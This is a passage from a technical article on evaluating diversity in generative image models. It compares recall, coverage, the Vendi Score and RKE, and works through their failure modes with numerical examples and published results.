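Losing a mode that holds 0.1% of the data lowers recall by at most 0.001. For a recall of 0.7 measured with n reference images, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/n). This is about 0.002 with 50,000 images and 0.0046 with 10,000, a common choice in recent work, so both standard errors are larger than the drop in recall. Reducing the standard error to 0.0005, half the maximum drop, would take 840,000 real images, about two thirds of ImageNet.

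Testing two models on the same reference images removes the part of this error that comes from how easy or hard those images are. But each model's generated set is also random, so some reference images will pass for one model and fail for the other by chance. If 10% of the reference images do, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.1/50,000), or 0.0014, which is still larger than the effect.

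The loss is easy to see in the individual results, though. About 50 of the 50,000 reference images belong to the lost mode. About 35 of them would have passed before, and none pass now. Averaging over the other 49,950 images hides this, so an evaluator should also break recall down by group.

*Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs* describes Ravel, a Google Research tool that sorts real and generated images into a chosen number of clusters, such as 250 or 1,000, and averages the individual recall results within each cluster. The user can then sort the clusters by recall and view the real and generated images side by side. If 1,000 clusters of 50 real images each all had a true pass rate of 70%, chance would leave the worst cluster with about 25 passes, so a cluster with none would stand out. The clusters only help the user find gaps, so a poor clustering can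 hide a missing mode by scattering it over several clusters, but it can't change the overall recall.

### Choosing the reference images

The evaluator has to choose between training images and images held out from training. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues described StyleGAN's recall as approximately the fraction of the training set that the generator can reproduce. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) compared 41 image generators and also used training images, including 100 from each ImageNet class.

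Training images suit the study of mode collapse because they show what the model has lost from the data it received. But a copy of a training image always passes the recall test for that image, no matter how little the model has learned. Stein and colleagues found exact copies in the output of most models trained on CIFAR-10, which has few images and many duplicates, but no conclusive evidence of pixel-level copying on ImageNet or two other large collections. The choice between training and held-out images therefore matters most for small datasets, where it is sensible to compute recall on both. A much higher value on the training images suggests memorisation.

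Real and generated images also need to be prepared in the same way. Stein and colleagues traced a difference of 1.0 in one face generator's FID entirely to the method used to shrink the photographs. Recall uses the same kind of features as FID, so a mismatch in resizing can affect it too.

The reference set can be another model's output instead of real data. In *DistillAlign*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained fast video generators to imitate a slower "teacher" model and compared their output with the teacher's videos. They measured coverage rather than recall, and in one pipeline it fell from 0.648 to 0.527 during the last stage of training. Such a comparison shows what the fast model lost relative to its teacher, but it cannot detect modes that the teacher had already lost.

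### Choosing the feature extractor

Distances between raw pixels measure similarity poorly because shifting an object slightly changes thousands of pixels. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues instead used features from the second fully connected layer, near the output, of VGG-16, a network trained to classify photographs. Earlier work had shown that neighbours in this space are images with similar content. They also tried features from earlier layers, which keep more of the spatial layout, and found them considerably worse. They attribute this to the limited sample, which rarely contains two images with nearly the same layout, so few images would have close neighbours. Recall responded to truncation in much the same way with Inception features as with VGG-16 features.

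Stein and colleagues later argued that Inception should be replaced. They had more than 1,000 paid participants judge whether images were real or generated. Outside CIFAR-10, no common measure computed with Inception features correlated strongly with these judgements, and Inception-based scores ranked diffusion models too low. Heat maps suggested a reason. In face photographs, the regions that most influenced Inception's features were typically outside the face, and in bedroom images the influence was concentrated on a single object.

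Stein and colleagues recommended DINOv2, a network trained without labels on 142 million images. Its features usually reflect the whole scene as well as the main objects. Processing 50,000 images with it took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

This is strong evidence against Inception, but it only indirectly supports using DINOv2 for recall, because the participants judged realism, not diversity, and the improvement was clearest for the Fréchet distance. Stein and colleagues also reported that recall does not capture diversity alone.

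An encoder can reveal a loss of variety only if its features represent that variety. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) showed this with text in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. Diversity measures could not detect differences in the range of topics when the encoder was designed to represent writing style.

The same problem could be serious in medicine. Stein and colleagues tested only pictures of recognisable objects, and left open whether their recommendation carries over to medical images. An encoder trained on the relevant kind of scan is the natural alternative, but it needs checking too. An evaluator can find the nearest neighbours of some scans in the feature space and ask a specialist whether they are similar in the ways that matter. If scans with and without a tumour are routinely neighbours, recall may stay high for a model that never generates scans with tumours.

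### Choosing k and the sample size

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used k = 3 and 50,000 images from each distribution. A larger k makes the balls around the generated images bigger, so they cover more of the true support but also more of the space outside it. Precision and recall both increased with k, except where they saturated near 0 or 1. In tests with several datasets and GANs, k = 3 usually avoided this saturation. They chose 50,000 images because that was already standard for FID, and found that the number of images affected the results only weakly.

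A calculation helps to explain both findings. On average, the ball around a generated image contains a share k/n of the generated distribution's probability. There are n balls, so a fresh sample from the same model lies in k of them on average, whatever n is. If the balls were spread at random, about 95% of fresh samples would lie in at least one ball when k = 3, and 99% when k = 5. In practice the balls overlap unevenly, which is one reason why Sykes and colleagues' two batches from a single model scored only about 0.73.

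The sample size still matters for small modes. Stein and colleagues used k = 5 with 10,000 images, so each ball held 0.05% of the generated distribution on average, compared with 0.006% under the 2019 settings. A typical ImageNet class then supplies ten generated images instead of 50. That is closer to k, and the six-point example showed that recall can miss a lost mode when a surviving mode supplies no more than k images. Li and colleagues used 256 videos per model, so a mode with 1% of the videos would supply two or three.

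Sample size also limits recall within a single class. Stein and colleagues had 100 generated images for each ImageNet class and judged that too few for reliable nearest-neighbour estimates. Ravel's method avoids part of the problem because it computes the balls from all the generated images before grouping the results.

Changing any of these settings changes the scores, often by different amounts for different models. Two published comparisons on the same bedroom photographs show how large the effect can be. Friedman and Dieng used Inception features and listed recalls of 0.51 for ADM, a diffusion model, and 0.48 for a StyleGAN model, a gap of 0.03. (They call the second model StyleGAN2, but its FID matches the one published for the original StyleGAN.) Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026), in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, used DINOv2 features and listed 0.75 for ADM and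 0.41 for StyleGAN, a gap of 0.34. Recalls from different papers therefore can't be ranked against each other unless the reference set, image preparation, features, k and sample sizes all match.

### Lemons, broccoli and training runs

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used recall to study BigGAN, a GAN that generates ImageNet pictures by class. They selected four classes that BigGAN's developers considered easy, or similar ones, and four difficult classes. The easy classes are mostly textures without a precise overall structure, while the difficult ones often involve exact shapes or human faces. For each class, they compared all of the roughly 1,300 training images with the same number of generated images.

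BigGAN's precision was high for the easy classes, as expected. But its recall was very low for some of them, including "Lemon" and "Broccoli", which means it missed much of the variety in the real images even though the FIDs for these classes were quite good.

FID did not detect this because it measures distance on an absolute scale, and lemons do not vary much. In one dimension, with equal means, FID is (σ_real − σ_gen)². It is therefore 0.01 when a model halves the spread of a uniform class, from σ_real = 0.2 to σ_gen = 0.1, and also when a model reduces the spread of a varied class by only a tenth, from 1 to 0.9. Recall doesn't have this problem, because the size of the balls adapts to the spacing of the samples.

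The difficult classes had clearly higher recall. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues inspected the images and concluded that BigGAN had learned much of the variation within these classes. That is plausible, but precision was also lower there. Poor samples scattered over a wide area have large balls, which can also raise recall.

They also used the two measures to compare versions of StyleGAN during training. FID could change by as much as 14% from one saved version to the next, and the usual practice was to keep the version with the best FID. With precision and recall there is no single best version, so they kept every version that no other version beat on both. This made the effect of each design choice easier to see. Removing a layer intended to increase variation raised precision and lowered recall, which confirmed that the layer worked. Turning off progressive growing, a method that trains the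 network on gradually larger images, lowered both. FID tended to be better for designs with high recall than for those with high precision.

### Two scores that need no reference set

The Vendi Score and the Rényi Kernel Entropy (RKE) score also work without a list of modes, and they use no real images at all. Both use the eigenvalues λᵢ of the matrix of similarities between the n generated images, divided by n:

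Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ) and RKE = 1/Σ λᵢ².

*Towards a Scalable Reference-Free Evaluation of Generative Models* (2024) presents the two as members of one family of entropies. RKE is easier to compute because Σ λᵢ² is the average squared similarity over all pairs of images, which can be calculated without finding the eigenvalues. *Be More Diverse than the Most Diverse* (2024) calls the RKE score a "mode count".

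Vendi and RKE both equal m when there are m equally common modes, with similarity 1 within each mode and 0 between modes. They differ when some modes are rare. Suppose one mode holds half of the samples and 50 others hold 1% each. Vendi is then 14.1 and RKE is 3.9. If 25 of the rare modes vanish and the other 25 double in weight, Vendi falls to 10.0, but RKE only falls to 3.8. Ideal recall falls from 1 to 0.75. RKE is a poor detector of lost rare modes because it squares the mode weights, which makes it depend mostly on the common modes.

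Neither the Vendi Score nor RKE measures whether a model's variety matches the variety in the real data. Suppose the real data have ten equally common modes, and a model produces five of them plus five kinds of image that don't exist in the data. Vendi and RKE are both 10, the same as for the real data, but recall and precision are both 0.5. Friedman and Dieng acknowledge that even random noise can get a high Vendi Score.

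When modes cannot be counted, disagreements between recall and other diversity measures are hard to interpret. On photographs of cats, Friedman and Dieng found that ADM had the highest recall of three models, 0.52, but the lowest Vendi Score, 13.09. A transformer-based model had a recall of 0.48 and a Vendi Score of 14.91, close to the real photographs' 15.12. They suggested that ADM might be producing many near-duplicates. But the transformer-based model also had the lowest precision and the worst FID of the three, so some of its extra variety may have come from unrealistic cats.

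A change in either score can also have several causes. Su and colleagues tested 21 diversity measures on simulated clusters, changing only the number of clusters, how evenly the points were shared among them, or how far apart they were. No measure responded to just one of these. Vendi and RKE responded to all three, so a fall in the score could mean that modes were dropped, became less balanced or moved closer together. The tests used simulated points and text rather than images, but the formulas are the same.

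Vendi can rise even when diversity within modes falls, because it also increases with the distance between modes. If a model has two equally common modes, each consisting of copies of one image, Vendi is 1.75 when the two images have a similarity of 0.5. It rises to 2 when their similarity drops to 0, although the model still makes only two images. Stein and colleagues found a similar effect in DiT, a diffusion model that generates ImageNet pictures by class. Stronger guidance made the images within each class visibly more alike and lowered the Vendi Scores computed within classes, but the score for all classes together rose with almost every encoder. They therefore recommend computing Vendi within each class, which works for ImageNet but requires labels.

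### Why Vendi depends on the sample size

Farnia and colleagues proved that the expected logarithm of the Vendi Score never falls as the number of samples grows. If one of n + 1 samples is left out at random, the matrix that determines the score is, on average, the same as the matrix for all n + 1. The logarithm of the score is the entropy of this matrix. Entropy is concave, so the entropy of an average is at least the average of the entropies. The full set therefore has an expected entropy at least as high as that of the smaller set.

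The effect can be large. A perfect model of 1,000 equally common, well-separated modes should score 1,000, but 1,000 samples from it score only about 564, because chance makes some modes appear several times and others not at all. With 10,000 samples the score is about 950. If Friedman and Dieng used the customary 10,000 images in their comparison, this probably explains most of why the original Stacked MNIST data had an effective number of modes of 950.8 rather than 1,000.

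On ImageNet, the Vendi Score of real photographs was still rising at 20,000 images. Farnia and colleagues stopped there because the exact calculation requires too much computation beyond that point with the similarity function they used. Scores may not be comparable even within a single paper, since they list ImageNet itself at 2,534 in one comparison and 1,748 in another.

RKE converges with far fewer samples than Vendi. Each image has a similarity of 1 with itself, and in a sample of n images these self-pairs add about 1/n to the average squared similarity. If the true RKE is 37, the average squared similarity is 0.027, and with 1,000 samples the extra 0.001 lowers the score only to about 35.7. However, RKE is less sensitive than Vendi to rare modes.

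### Six ImageNet models compared

In February 2026, Farnia and colleagues published all four diversity measures for six models trained on ImageNet. They used Stein and colleagues' code for recall and coverage.

| Model | Recall | Coverage | RKE | Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM (diffusion) | 0.79 | 0.89 | 29.74 | 2,280 |
| LDM (diffusion) | 0.76 | 0.93 | 34.13 | 2,155 |
| RQ-Transformer | 0.76 | 0.59 | 29.23 | 2,214 |
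| GigaGAN | 0.74 | 0.70 | 30.59 | 2,174 |
| StyleGAN-XL (GAN) | 0.74 | 0.96 | 31.27 | 2,210 |
| BigGAN | 0.44 | 0.57 | 26.91 | 1,655 |
| Real images | – | – | 36.82 | 2,534 |

BigGAN is last on every measure, and its recall is 0.30 below the next model's. This is good evidence that it lost far more diversity than the others. The order of the other five models depends on the measure. ADM leads on recall and Vendi, StyleGAN-XL on coverage, and LDM on RKE.

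Recall and coverage disagree most about RQ-Transformer and StyleGAN-XL. The two models have almost the same recall, but StyleGAN-XL has a coverage of 0.96 and RQ-Transformer only 0.59. A distant generated image can count towards recall if its own ball is large enough, but not towards coverage, which uses the radii of the real images. RQ-Transformer's samples may therefore be scattered around the real images rather than among them. Precision would help to check this, but it isn't included in the comparison. Stein and colleagues measured an FID of 9.71 for RQ-Transformer and 2.91 for StyleGAN-XL, which fits this explanation.

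LDM ranks first on RKE but fifth on Vendi. Rare modes influence Vendi more than RKE, so LDM may spread its output evenly over the common kinds of image while missing rarer ones. But the difference in rank is weak evidence for this, because the five Vendi Scores differ by only 6% and also depend on how clearly each model separates the classes.

All six models scored below the real images on Vendi and RKE. Farnia and colleagues found the same pattern on other datasets and concluded that current generators systematically lose diversity. Neither score is a literal count of modes, since ImageNet has 1,000 labelled classes and the real images score 37 on one measure and 2,534 on the other. The comparison also doesn't include the recall of one set of real images against another, so it doesn't show how far ADM's recall of 0.79 is from the best achievable value.

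A second experiment is more informative about the measures, because the likely direction of the change is known. Farnia and colleagues trained StyleGAN-XL on all of ImageNet, half of it and a tenth of it.

| Training data | Recall | Coverage | RKE | Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.74 | 0.96 | 31.27 | 2,203 |
| Half | 0.59 | 0.94 | 20.80 | 1,432 |
| A tenth | 0.42 | 0.93 | 14.95 | 255 |

Recall, RKE and Vendi all fell sharply, while coverage hardly moved. If the subsets were random, even the smallest contained about 130 images of each class, so the models probably lost variety within classes more than they lost whole classes. Coverage can stay high in that case, because one generated image can be close enough to many real ones to cover them.

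The results for LDM trained on faces were similar. Halving the training set cut recall from 0.44 to 0.22 and left coverage at 0.74. With a quarter of the faces, recall was 0.03 and coverage 0.52. The experiment shows that recall can detect a decline in the diversity of natural images that coverage almost entirely misses. Which measure was the most accurate is still unclear, because nobody knows how much diversity these models lost.

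## When recall gives the wrong answer

Recall can rise while a model loses modes, usually because the balls around the generated samples have grown. Each ball's radius is the distance to another generated sample, so having a few outliers, or too few samples, produces larger balls that contain more real data.

### One stray sample

In the six-point example, a model that had lost the mode at 10 got a recall of 4/6 with k = 1. Replacing its sample at 5.12 with a stray at 20 raises recall to 6/6. The stray's nearest neighbour is at 5.05, so its ball has a radius of 14.95 and covers everything from 5.05 to 34.95, including both real points of the lost mode. Precision falls to 5/6 because the stray is far from the real data.

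Precision is clearly low here only because one sample in six is a stray. Suppose a model has collapsed onto the central mode of the 25-mode grid, and 4 of its 10,000 samples land at (20, 0), (−20, 0), (0, 20) and (0, −20). With k = 3, the three nearest neighbours of each stray are in the central cluster, so each stray's ball reaches almost to the centre of the grid. Together, the four balls contain the other 24 modes. Recall is therefore close to 1 even though the model produces only one mode, and the strays lower precision by only 0.0004. Raising k doesn't help, because it makes the balls slightly larger.

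The problem can get worse in feature spaces with many dimensions, because the volume of a ball in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of its radius (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025, *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*). In ten dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the volume by 1,024.

Thanh-Tung and Tran (2020) show in *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* that a model can get perfect nearest-neighbour recall with only two samples, if they are the two training examples that lie farthest apart. With k = 1, the radius of the ball around each sample is the distance between the two, which is the largest in the training set, so each ball contains the whole set. This is an extreme case, because a second copy of either example would reduce the radius of that example's ball to zero. But Thanh-Tung and Tran also trained GANs on MNIST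 with a learning rate high enough to make the models collapse, and one of the failed models still had a recall of 1.

Ordinary models also produce outliers. In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) took images from StyleGAN and set aside the most isolated ones, about one for every ten others, which tended to be distorted or odd. Adding them back raised recall by more than 11% on celebrity faces and 15% on bedrooms. Some of that rise may reflect real diversity, since an isolated image can also be a good picture of something rare. However, a second measure of diversity, which outliers barely affect, rose by less than 2%.

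### Coverage, which puts the balls around real samples

That second measure was coverage, which Naeem and colleagues proposed as a replacement for recall. It draws a ball around each real sample x, with a radius r(x) equal to the distance to its k-th nearest real neighbour, and counts the balls that contain at least one generated sample:

coverage = (1/N) Σ g(xᵢ), where g(x) = 1 if ‖y − x‖ ≤ r(x) for at least one generated y, and 0 otherwise.

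In the six-point example, every real ball has a radius of 0.1. With or without the stray, the balls around 0, 0.1, 5 and 5.1 contain generated samples and the balls around 10 and 10.1 do not, so coverage is 4/6. For the collapsed model on the grid, coverage is about 0.04, the correct share for one mode in 25. An outlier among the real samples also has little effect on coverage, because its large ball adds at most one covered sample.

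Coverage also has a known value for a perfect model. Take one real sample and rank all the other samples, real and generated, by their distance from it. Its ball contains no generated sample only if the k nearest are all real. If both sets come from the same distribution, every ordering of real and generated samples is equally likely. With N real and M generated samples, the expected coverage is therefore

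1 − [(N − 1)(N − 2)…(N − k)] / [(M + N − 1)(M + N − 2)…(M + N − k)].

When the two sets are large and equal in size, each of the k nearest samples has about an even chance of being real, so the expected coverage of a perfect model is close to 1 − 1/2ᵏ. That is 0.5 for k = 1, 0.875 for k = 3 and 0.969 for k = 5, regardless of the data's distribution or number of dimensions. Naeem and colleagues chose k = 5 to put this value above 0.95.

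Recall has no such benchmark. A real sample counts towards recall if it lies in at least one of the balls around the generated samples. These balls overlap by an amount that depends on the shape and dimension of the data, so the chance of missing all of them has no simple formula. When Naeem and colleagues compared two identical Gaussians in 64 dimensions, recall was 0.67 and coverage was 0.97. Recall also took clearly different values for matched sets of face features. A recall of 0.67 can therefore be as good as possible in one feature space and a sign of lost diversity in another.

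### When coverage is too generous

One generated sample can lie inside the balls around many real samples, so a few well-placed generated samples can cover a lot of real data. In *M3-Score*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026) showed this by accident while testing a detector for copied images. They compared 500 brain scans from a diffusion model with 500 real scans and measured a coverage of 0.384. Replacing 50 of the generated scans with near-copies of real ones raised coverage to 0.674, an increase of about 145 real scans.

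Coverage can fail to detect shrinkage. *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (Park and Kim, 2023) compares a 64-dimensional Gaussian with narrower ones that have the same centre. Coverage stayed at 1 even when the narrower Gaussian had only a fifth of the variance, while recall fell as it should.

They found the same kind of error on ImageNet photographs. Guidance, which makes images less varied, lowered the recall of the diffusion model ADM from 0.69 to 0.61 but raised its coverage from 0.88 to 0.96. BigGAN had a coverage of 0.95 and a recall of only 0.40. Better-looking images probably fall inside the balls around more of the real images, which would outweigh the loss of variety. The choice of features also matters, since these figures used Inception features and BigGAN came last on both measures in the earlier comparison with DINOv2 features.

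Coverage is therefore safer than recall when a model produces strays, but less sensitive when modes shrink. It is better to report both.

### Modes that have almost vanished

Like strays, samples in a mode with k or fewer generated samples have oversized balls, which reach into other modes, as in the six-point example with k = 3. Recall can therefore jump just before a mode disappears.

Suppose the real data has three equal modes at 0, 5 and 10. A model has already dropped the mode at 5. Of its 1,000 samples, fewer and fewer are at 10, and the rest are at 0. The table uses k = 3 for recall and k = 5 for coverage, the values their inventors recommend. To keep the example simple, recall counts every mode with enough samples as fully covered.

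| Generated samples at 10 | Recall | Expected coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

When the model produces four samples at 10, each has three neighbours nearby, so the balls stay small. When it produces only three, the third neighbour of each is in the mode at 0, so the balls stretch across the gap and include the mode at 5, which the model never produces. Recall therefore reaches 1 when the model has nearly lost its second mode, then falls to 0.33 when no samples remain at 10.

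Coverage falls smoothly because the balls around the real samples stay the same. It also falls early, because 100 samples are already too few to cover the mode at 10 well. This early drop is a useful warning, though an evaluator who cares only about support might object to it.

The error occurs when a mode's share of the output is about k/n or less. With n = 50,000 samples and k = 3, that share is 0.006%, so the error affects only very rare modes. With n = 500 and k = 5, it is 1%, which is large enough to matter. The best fix is to generate more samples. If that isn't possible, a smaller k narrows the range of affected modes.

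The evaluator can also spot the error in the individual results by checking which generated image's ball contains each real image that passes the recall test. If a whole group of real images lies only in balls centred on a different kind of image, the model has probably lost that group.

### Discarding samples can raise recall

Nishankar and colleagues also tested the effect of removing generated images. They put their 500 generated brain scans in a random order and removed 20%, 40%, 60% and then 80% of them, keeping the same 500 real scans and k = 5 throughout. Recall rose from 0.086 to 0.308, while coverage fell from 0.384 to 0.152. They repeated the test with features from each of the twelve blocks of their image encoder, and the two measures moved in opposite directions every time.

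The paper's explanation, that recall rose because the remaining balls grew, is convincing. If the real and generated distributions matched, having fewer balls would roughly offset their larger size. But in this experiment the balls around the generated scans covered few of the real scans to begin with, and larger balls could extend into regions where the model produced nothing.

Nishankar and colleagues discarded images at random, so every kind of scan lost about the same share, and the model itself did not change. The experiment therefore tests sensitivity to the number of samples, but doesn't show how either measure responds when a model stops producing one kind of scan. They go too far in calling it a test of mode dropping and concluding that coverage responds correctly.

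Coverage would have fallen even for a perfect model. With 500 real scans and k = 5, such a model's expected coverage is 0.97 for 500 generated scans and 0.60 for 100. The measured fall, from 0.384 to 0.152, was proportionally steeper, but much of it also came from the smaller number of generated scans. Neither measure gives a fair comparison between a model with 500 generated images and one with 100.

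Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that the number of images affected recall only weakly, but they used far larger sets than studies of medical images, which often have only a few hundred. The effect of sample size therefore deserves more attention in medical studies.

### Why recall is lopsided in high dimensions

Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed (2023), in *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity*, found an error that occurs without strays or rare modes. In their main example, the real samples are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1, and the generated samples lie on a sphere with the same centre and a different radius s. The surfaces never touch, so precision and recall should both be near zero unless s is close to 1. Both behave this way in two or three dimensions, but in high dimensions one of them approaches 1.

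This happens because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. By Pythagoras' theorem, two generated samples are about s√2 apart, two real samples are about √2 apart, and a real sample is about √(1 + s²) from a generated one. With any practical number of samples, even nearest neighbours are about this far apart.

For recall, the generated balls have a radius of about s√2. They contain the real samples if √(1 + s²) ≤ s√2, which simplifies to s ≥ 1. For coverage, the real balls have a radius of about √2, and they contain the generated samples if s ≤ 1. The same calculation for precision also gives s ≤ 1. In the limit of many dimensions, the values are:

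| Measure | Generated sphere inside the real one | Generated sphere outside the real one |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0 |
| Recall | 0 | 1 |
| Coverage | 1 | 0 |
| The smaller of recall and coverage | 0 | 0 |

Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed proved the limits for precision and recall when one distribution lies on a sphere, if the number of samples grows more slowly than exponentially with the dimension. Enough samples would eliminate the error, but nobody could collect that many in a space of hundreds of dimensions.

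The same geometry explains why coverage did not detect the narrower Gaussians. In 64 dimensions, a sample from a standard Gaussian lies about 8 units from the centre, while its fifth nearest neighbour among 10,000 others is typically about 8.5 units away. A generated sample at the centre therefore falls inside the ball around nearly every real sample.

When used to detect mode collapse, recall can exaggerate a slight contraction of the samples, so a recall near zero does not prove that the model has lost nearly all its variety. Recall can also miss a loss of variety in a model that scatters its samples too widely.

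To check whether this happens with real images, Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed changed the contrast of training photographs and compared them with unaltered test photographs, using VGG-16 features. Washed-out images, with 0.4 times the normal contrast, had higher precision than images with normal contrast. Over-exposed images, with twice the normal contrast, had higher recall than the washed-out ones, although the subjects in both sets were equally varied. The results were similar with k = 3 and k = 5. This is good evidence that the effect is not limited to spheres, though most models have more complex faults than a uniform change in contrast.

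The proposed fix, symmetric recall, is the smaller of recall and coverage. These two err in opposite directions, so at least one of them is low on either side of the real data. In the contrast test, symmetric precision and symmetric recall stayed below 0.5 at both extremes.

Among the ImageNet models, the smaller value would flag both RQ-Transformer, which did well on recall but not on coverage, and the StyleGAN-XL trained on a tenth of the data, for which the reverse was true. But symmetric recall can't be higher than ordinary recall, so it can also be well below 1 for a perfect model.

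### A softer boundary

Park and Kim addressed the outlier problem by changing the shape of the test. In the 2019 version, a real sample just inside a ball counts fully and one just outside counts for nothing. Their probabilistic recall instead gives each pair of a real sample x and a generated sample y a score that falls steadily with distance:

p(x, y) = 1 − ‖x − y‖/R if the distance is at most R, and 0 otherwise.

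It then combines the scores for each real sample as if they were independent probabilities:

probabilistic recall = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − Πⱼ (1 − p(xᵢ, yⱼ))].

All the balls share one radius R, which Park and Kim set to 1.2 times the average distance from a generated sample to its fourth nearest generated neighbour, so an outlier can't have a huge ball. They tested the sloping score and the shared radius separately and together on the matching version of precision. Each change reduced the effect of an outlier, and the combination worked best.

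In the six-point example, with k = 1 instead of 4, probabilistic recall rises from 0.42 to 0.67 when the stray appears, because one stray in six increases the average distance from 0.04 to 2.5. But R is then only about 3, so no ball reaches the lost mode at 10, which still contributes nothing. With thousands of samples, one stray would usually change the average very little. Where strays are common, the median would be safer than the mean for setting the radius. Salvy and colleagues use the median to cap the balls in their measure of realism, while *CADMA* caps its balls at the mean.

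Probabilistic recall also detected an effect of guidance that coverage missed: it fell from 0.73 to 0.59 for ADM. However, a shared radius does not remove the high-dimensional asymmetry. In the example with two spheres and many samples, multiplying the typical distance by 1.2 only moves the point where the score switches from 0 to 1, from s = 1 to about s = 0.73.

None of these repairs is complete. *Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested six pairs of realism and diversity measures on simple artificial distributions. The diversity measures included recall, coverage, symmetric recall and probabilistic recall. Every measure failed many of the tests. Some tests required values close to 0 or 1 in extreme cases, and a measure can fail those and still rank two models correctly. But a measure that does well on the problem it was designed to solve may still handle the others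 badly.

### Checks to run on a recall value

The first check is to compute a baseline recall between two separate sets of real images, using the same features, k and sample sizes as for the model. If the baseline is 0.70, a model that scores 0.68 has lost little diversity that recall can detect.

The two real sets must be comparable. Nishankar and colleagues took one slice from each of 500 patients and used different patients for the second set. The coverage between the sets was 0.970, almost exactly the expected 0.969. When they chose the reference scans in filename order, the two sets came from different hospitals and their measure of realism detected a difference. Computing coverage along with recall therefore tests the baseline with little extra work. If two real sets score well below 0.97 with k = 5 and equal sizes, the evaluator should look for a difference in how they were collected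 or prepared.

Sample counts should be the same for every model. Recomputing recall after randomly discarding half of the generated images is also useful. A clear rise in recall suggests that the score depends on balls that extend beyond where the model produces samples.

Computing recall at several values of k, such as 3, 5 and 10, can reveal nearly lost modes. Recall normally increases with k, but a sudden jump at some k suggests that a mode has only about k generated samples. In the three-mode example with four generated samples at 10, recall is 0.67 with k = 3 and 1 with k = 4. Similar recall at every k does not rule out strays or the high-dimensional asymmetry, because neither depends much on k.

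Finally, the evaluator should look at the generated images with the largest balls. *Rarity Score* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2022) sorted real images by the distance to their nearest neighbours and found that those with the smallest distances were typical of their dataset, while those with the largest were highly unusual. A large ball around a generated image can therefore mean that the image is rare but convincing, or that it has failed. A failed image will usually lie outside the balls around the real images, so the precision test offers a first guess, but a person should check.

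Removing the largest 1% of the balls and recomputing recall shows how much of the score depends on them. If recall hardly changes, stray points are not inflating it. In the six-point example, removing the ball centred at 20 lowers recall from 1 to 3/6.

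## Testing diversity measures by removing modes on purpose

When two measures disagree about how much diversity a trained image model has lost, an evaluator can't tell from the model's output which is right, because the true loss is unknown. The evaluator can instead cause a loss of known size and test the measures on that.

The test needs a labelled dataset such as CIFAR-10. The evaluator splits it at random into two equal sets, calls one "real" and treats the other as the output of a perfect model. The evaluator then removes images of some classes from the second set, a few at a time, and checks whether the diversity measure falls as it should.

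The real and generated sets must have no images in common. Otherwise, many real images would have a generated neighbour at distance zero, and coverage would start at exactly 1. The number of generated images must also stay fixed, so an image from a surviving class must replace each one removed. When Nishankar and colleagues discarded generated brain scans without replacing them, recall rose because the balls around the remaining scans grew.

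### One mode at a time, or all of them together

Suppose there are ten equally common modes, and every removed sample is replaced with one from a single favoured mode. The evaluator can remove the other nine modes one after another, which causes mode dropping from the first step. Alternatively, the evaluator can thin all nine at the same rate, which causes only mode imbalance until they disappear together at the end.

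An evaluator can measure the loss by the probability mass shared by the real and generated distributions, Σ min(P, Q), summed over the modes. This shared mass falls in proportion to the number of samples moved, whether modes are removed outright or thinned. Ideal recall falls by 0.1 with each mode removed outright, but under thinning it stays at 1 until the nine modes are empty and then drops to 0.1.

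Measured recall behaves much like the ideal because the balls around the remaining samples grow. If a mode loses 80% of its samples, a fifth of the balls remain, but each covers five times as much of the mode. Recall therefore hardly changes until a mode has about k samples left.

Coverage reacts earlier, but still late. Suppose a mode keeps a fraction q of its generated samples. Each neighbour of a real sample in that mode is then real with probability 1/(1 + q), instead of the even chance that applies to a perfect model, so with large sets the expected coverage of the mode is

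1 − 1/(1 + q)ᵏ.

With k = 5, the formula gives 0.97 for an intact mode and 0.87 for one that has lost half its samples. A ball counts as covered whether it contains one generated sample or twenty, so losing most of the first samples doesn't change coverage. The table applies the formula to the ten modes.

| Share of samples taken from each of nine modes | Shared probability | Ideal recall | Expected coverage, k = 5 | Expected coverage, k = 10 |
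|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If the evaluator instead removes five of the nine modes outright, shared probability, ideal recall and coverage all fall to about 0.5.

### What the removal tests found

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested recall only by adding or removing whole modes, so their test could not show that recall is insensitive to thinning. Naeem and colleagues tried both removal and thinning on a mixture of ten Gaussians in 64 dimensions. When they removed modes one at a time, recall and coverage both fell gradually. When they thinned nine modes together, coverage again fell gradually, but recall did not detect the change until the tenth mode held 90% of the samples, and it dropped suddenly when only that mode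 was left.

The result was the same with MNIST digits, with zeros as the favoured class. Recall did not detect the loss until more than 90% of the images were zeros. The text calls this "sequential dropping", but the caption describes a rising share of zeros, and recall's late response also suggests thinning of the other digits. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that recall misses digits that have disappeared completely.

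In the thinning tests, coverage detected imbalance between modes better than recall did. Naeem and colleagues concluded that coverage is better at detecting mode dropping, but no mode was missing in these tests until the last step. Recall measures support, so it correctly stayed high until then. This is a defect only if the generated samples also need to have the right proportion of each mode.

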